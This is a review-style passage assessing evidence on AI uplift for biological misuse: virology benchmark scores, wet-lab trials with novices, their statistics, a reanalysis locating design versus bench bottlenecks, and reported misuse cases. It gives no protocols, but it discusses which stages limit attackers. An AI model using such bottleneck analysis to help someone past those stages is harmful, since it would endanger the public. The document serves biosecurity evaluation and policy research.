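| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

As evidence that many people acquire the basic skills, they cite the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition. Most of these students presumably had teachers, working laboratories and lawful supplies. The figures show that basic competence is common, but they are weaker evidence about how quickly someone working alone and in secret could reach it.

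The Soviet case is consistent with these estimates. The second facility seems to have struggled with adaptation and unfamiliar failures, and Jia and colleagues agree that the skills to handle these can take years to master. They disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about whether an attacker needs those skills. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills, and most of their conclusion depends on this claim. Outsiders can hardly check it because, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, specialists keep key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks confidential.

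### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), an attempt to measure practical knowledge directly. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctorates wrote 322 questions that are hard to answer with a web search. The questions concern practical laboratory problems and often include images. They typically describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the most likely cause.

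On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Time). In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each benchmark ten times. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period.

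Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who helped write the test, told Chow that it covers information that experienced colleagues pass on socially and that may not appear in any academic paper. Donoughe also said that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons had failed, and he therefore urges care in distributing a tool that might supply it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would agree about the history, but she takes it as a reason to doubt that AI changes much.

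The test supports only part of that argument. Written questions with gradable answers test knowledge that experts have managed to put into words. The high scores are therefore good evidence that models have absorbed much of the unwritten judgment that virologists share with one another. Epoch AI observes that such tests generally miss physical skill. It adds that not all tacit knowledge is physical, so the results should still concern anyone who had counted on tacit knowledge in general as a barrier. Olvera considers it an open question whether the VCT captures enough tacit knowledge to predict what people can do.

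The experts' scores are a reason for caution. These virologists presumably do competent laboratory work, yet they failed more than three-quarters of the questions in their own fields. Either the test concentrates on unusually hard problems, or competent work depends heavily on something other than solving them. Each question also includes a description of what happened, written by a specialist who knew which details mattered. A novice would have to notice those details before asking a model about them.

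SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends written tests on more modest grounds. They are cheap enough to repeat for each new model, whereas a large enough laboratory study costs millions of dollars. A low score despite serious efforts to get a model's best performance also suggests that the model does not pose the corresponding risk. The leading models now outscore experts on the VCT, so it can no longer provide this reassurance about them, but their high scores do not establish that they are dangerous either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports VCT results for a newer model, says that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. It also puts the full benchmark at 279 questions, so scores from different years may not be strictly comparable.

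### How the bottleneck depends on the actor

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly studies organisations that wanted a deployable weapon, while Jia and colleagues focus on individuals and consider any dangerous outcome. A state that needs reliable production and delivery must solve problems that an individual with a lower standard of success might avoid. Both accounts could therefore be largely correct.

However, small size alone does not remove the barriers. In a 2012 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Olvera notes that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists, and that one of its attempted biological attacks harmed nobody. But Aum Shinrikyo also wanted mass casualties, so its failure is only indirect evidence about someone with a more modest aim.

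Starting skill matters as much as the aim. A novice may lack bench skills, while a trained biologist may have them but lack specialised judgment. A state can hire people with both and still fail to coordinate them. In an invented example, success requires judgment, bench skill and integration. A novice's chances at these are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.2% overall, and a trained biologist's are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, or 5.4% overall. If a model raises the chance at judgment to 0.6 for both, the novice's chance of success rises sixfold, to 1.2%, while the biologist's only doubles, to 10.8%.

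The novice has the larger relative uplift but gains only one percentage point, while the biologist gains 5.4. Novices would add more to the total danger only if more than about five of them tried for every biologist who did. This is why Sandberg and Nelson's model includes the number of actors at each level of power as well as their estimated chances of success.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. They also want separate tests for other kinds of weapon, because the technical steps differ. They say companies cannot design all of these tests alone, because governments hold the classified intelligence about who might attack.

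Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, replies that such warnings rarely identify a group with both the intent and the ability, and that states with biological weapons programmes have little need for AI to design new agents. Mauroni accepts that a model without safeguards could help with the middle stages of an attack, but regards acquisition and delivery as large obstacles. If this is right, a dispute only about laboratory skill may be about the wrong stages. However, Mauroni's main example is an angry loner with a high-school education, and Hersman and Nelson complain that this kind of person receives too much of the attention.

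SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI successfully to be those who were already almost capable, which fits the S-shaped curve in the risk-chain model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described scientists using Claude for biological work in ways that raised concern. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) gives the number of cases as five and quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who cautioned that nobody could determine a link to a state weapons programme. The argument that novices lack bench skill does not apply to users like these.

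A laboratory trial could test how high the barrier is for novices, but a small uplift would not settle the dispute. If bench skills take years to learn and models cannot teach them, both the group with a model and the internet-only group will fail. A model may also add little if people can learn the basic skills in weeks from existing resources, because both groups will then succeed. Researchers need to check how many people in the internet-only group complete the work to tell these possibilities apart.

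## Laboratory trials and the search for the limiting step, 2025 to 2026

In a wet-lab trial, people carry out physical laboratory tasks, here with harmless materials, and researchers test what they produce. Few researchers had published a trial comparing novices with and without an AI model before *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of biology laboratories attempted a routine three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and three of them finished at the first attempt. The other five had only the internet, and one of them finished at the first attempt. If the model made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least this much about one time in four by chance.

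Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the results partly reflect human coaching. The figures for second attempts are also inconsistent. The paper reports three successes out of five for the internet-only group but describes only two, one success followed by one more.

The pilot is more useful as a guide to designing such trials. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech repeatedly directed volunteers to a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model avoided this mistake, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that very few people can complete without AI, but in the next trial very few people completed the main tasks even with AI.

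### Active Site's trial of 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people, 77 to a group with AI models and the internet and 76 to an internet-only group. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

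Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

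The trial had five tasks, all harmless stand-ins. Three formed the core sequence: cell culture (keeping living cells healthy over several generations), an assembly task with a design part and a hands-on part, and the production of a stand-in for a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
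|---|---|---|
| Warm-up in handling liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Design and assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The risk ratio (the AI group's completion rate divided by the internet-only group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

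The AI group did best at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059, one-sided test for a benefit from AI). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and significant (p = 0.025). This subgroup result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one of several tasks and excludes people who may have stopped attending for reasons related to their group.

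The cell culture results also bear on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves within eight weeks. This supports the view of Jia and colleagues that novices can acquire basic laboratory skills in weeks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

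### Why the trial was underpowered

Almost everyone in both groups failed the core sequence. Only nine people completed it, so chance could have reversed the apparent direction of the effect. The risk ratio was 0.79, but it would have been 1.18 if two more people in the AI group had finished and 0.39 if two fewer had.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 completions. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

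They also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range.) For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for these models and users.

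Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 intermediate steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of the assembly task. This suggests a benefit, but the 21 results are not independent. Within a task, only people who have passed one step can pass the next, so an early lead tends to persist. More people in the AI group got started, and that alone could keep the group ahead for several steps.

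The same people evidently tended to succeed at both the assembly and production tasks. In the internet-only group, 18% completed the assembly task and 12% the production task. If the two outcomes were independent, about 2% would have completed both, but 6.6% did. In the AI group, the expected share was about 3% and the actual share 5.2%.

The low success rates surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may have underestimated how much of their own competence a beginner lacks, though with only 17 virologists this is a guess.

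### Stages outside the trial

The trial covered only part of the production stage. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and an inventory of materials, so participants did not have to acquire anything or set up a workplace. They also did each task separately, without having to use the product of one as the starting point for the next. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards linking steps in this way as one of the main obstacles in real weapons programmes. Hong and colleagues had also simplified the assembly task, and Active Site notes that the stand-in product is generally considered easier to make than at least one disease-causing virus.

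For these reasons, the 5% to 7% completion rate is probably too high an estimate for a novice who starts with nothing. In other ways it may be too low, because participants had only 156 hours, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask another person for help. Someone determined could keep trying for a year. These differences affect the absolute success rate more clearly than they affect uplift, because most of them applied to both groups.

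Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped in diagnosing what had gone wrong. However, people who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The AI group's confidence in the models declined between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

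### Large gains on computer-based tasks

In the same month, a second study found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biological problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed the experts, who could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

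In the study, ten people without scientific training answered many written questions, some with AI and some without, so much of the data on those questions comes from a few people. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each. A ratio of 4.16 can also describe an improvement from very poor to poor performance. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts the underlying accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it.

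The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The novices apparently missed some of the available help by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers, even when they had no physical work to do.

In a strict risk chain with independent stages, quadrupling the chance of success at one stage would quadruple the overall chance. The Active Site trial found nothing close to a fourfold overall increase. One reason it need not have is that answering questions well is different from completing a stage, as Walsh acknowledged. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist at CSET, makes the similar but narrower point that a model's ability to find errors planted in published protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

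The other reason is that people who pass one stage are often the ones who would pass the next. Suppose 20 of 100 novices can work out a sound design unaided, 20 can do the bench work, and 15 can do both. A model raises the number with a sound design to 80, including everyone who can do the bench work. Success at the design stage has quadrupled, but the number who complete the whole task rises only from 15 to 20, because most of the people the model helped cannot do the bench work.

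In this example, laboratory work is the limiting step by assumption. Many readers took the Active Site result to mean that it is the limiting step in practice, but the success rates alone could not establish that.

### The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which tried to find out where the AI group had failed. They used chat transcripts, study records and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what participants did in the assembly task. Participants first had to choose a design, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then carry it out by hand.

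Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. By the original study's count, 56 of those 60 chose correctly, but only 12 of the 56 completed the task. On those figures, design was easy and laboratory work was the bottleneck.

But many of the 56 had requested several wrong items along with the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt. They found that 31 of the 60 had used a design that could not have worked, which left 29 who had a chance of succeeding by hand.

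| Step | First coding | Coding from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 (78%) | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Used a workable design | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Succeeded by hand | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Each column multiplies to the same overall result, 12 of 77, or about 16%. The first coding counts 4 failures at design and 44 at the bench, while the second counts 31 at design and 17 at the bench. Nobody had recorded an error at the design step, so it had looked like a lack of manual skill at the bench.

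The estimated benefit of better advice depends heavily on which coding is used. If all 60 people had used a workable design and then succeeded at the hands-on rate in the table, about 13 would have completed the task under the first coding, one more than in the trial, and about 25 under the second. If they had kept the same designs but had perfect bench skills, 56 would have completed it under the first coding and 29 under the second. With the notebooks taken into account, design and bench work were roughly equal obstacles, so the assembly task no longer had one obvious bottleneck.

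The estimate of 25 is probably too high. The 29 people with a workable design may have been more able or more careful than the other 31, and so better at the bench. If the other 31 had workable designs but succeeded only half as often, total completions would have been about 18. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that hands-on success could be "as high as 41%", and acknowledge that people with a faulty design might have failed at the bench anyway. Classifying people by their last attempt may also misattribute some failures, because someone could have started with a workable design, failed at the bench and then switched to a worse one.

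Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which may explain why so many designs were wrong. Hong and colleagues had already reported frequent errors in this task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group but was about equally likely to request the right ones. Part of the apparent skill barrier was therefore a lack of correct explicit knowledge, which good enough models can supply.

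Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. That is a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial, but it does not show how much, because the novices would still have to follow the advice and do the bench work, at which 17 of the 29 people with a workable design failed. The reanalysis also does not change the original comparison, in which the internet-only group did about as well at the assembly task without AI.

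### Newer models and trained people

By early December 2026, no published trial had repeated Active Site's experiment with that year's models. Four new leading models appeared while the original trial was running, and its results came out about six months after it ended. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the study and works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed running such trials about twice a year. Writing for METR (2026), Righetti put the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and thought a shortage of people able to run trials was a bigger obstacle than money. A repeat should probably also be larger, because if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

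Parry and colleagues report that forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected little change in a 2026 repeat, with a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double the estimated risk. This makes sense because the estimate includes accidents and a novice who succeeds in the laboratory still has other stages to complete.

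Britain's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virological procedure as those using the internet alone. It also reported that novices with a language model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. The first result is about writing protocols, although the institute tested their feasibility in a real laboratory. The second shows that novices can succeed, but not how much the model contributed.

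Developers have become more concerned about their own models. Anthropic concluded from its capability assessments that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Other recent tests examine what models can do without a person doing the lab work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms.

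The largest gap in the laboratory evidence is the lack of trials with trained people. Both the Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial recruited novices, while the trials of biologists with doctoral training tested only their written plans. Trained people already have the bench skills at which many novices failed, so a correct design might be all they lack. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. But a specialist may already know most of what a model can offer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

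Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and work on new problems can't be scored against an established procedure. Such trials would also need closer oversight, because a task hard enough to challenge a specialist is more likely to produce knowledge that someone could misuse.
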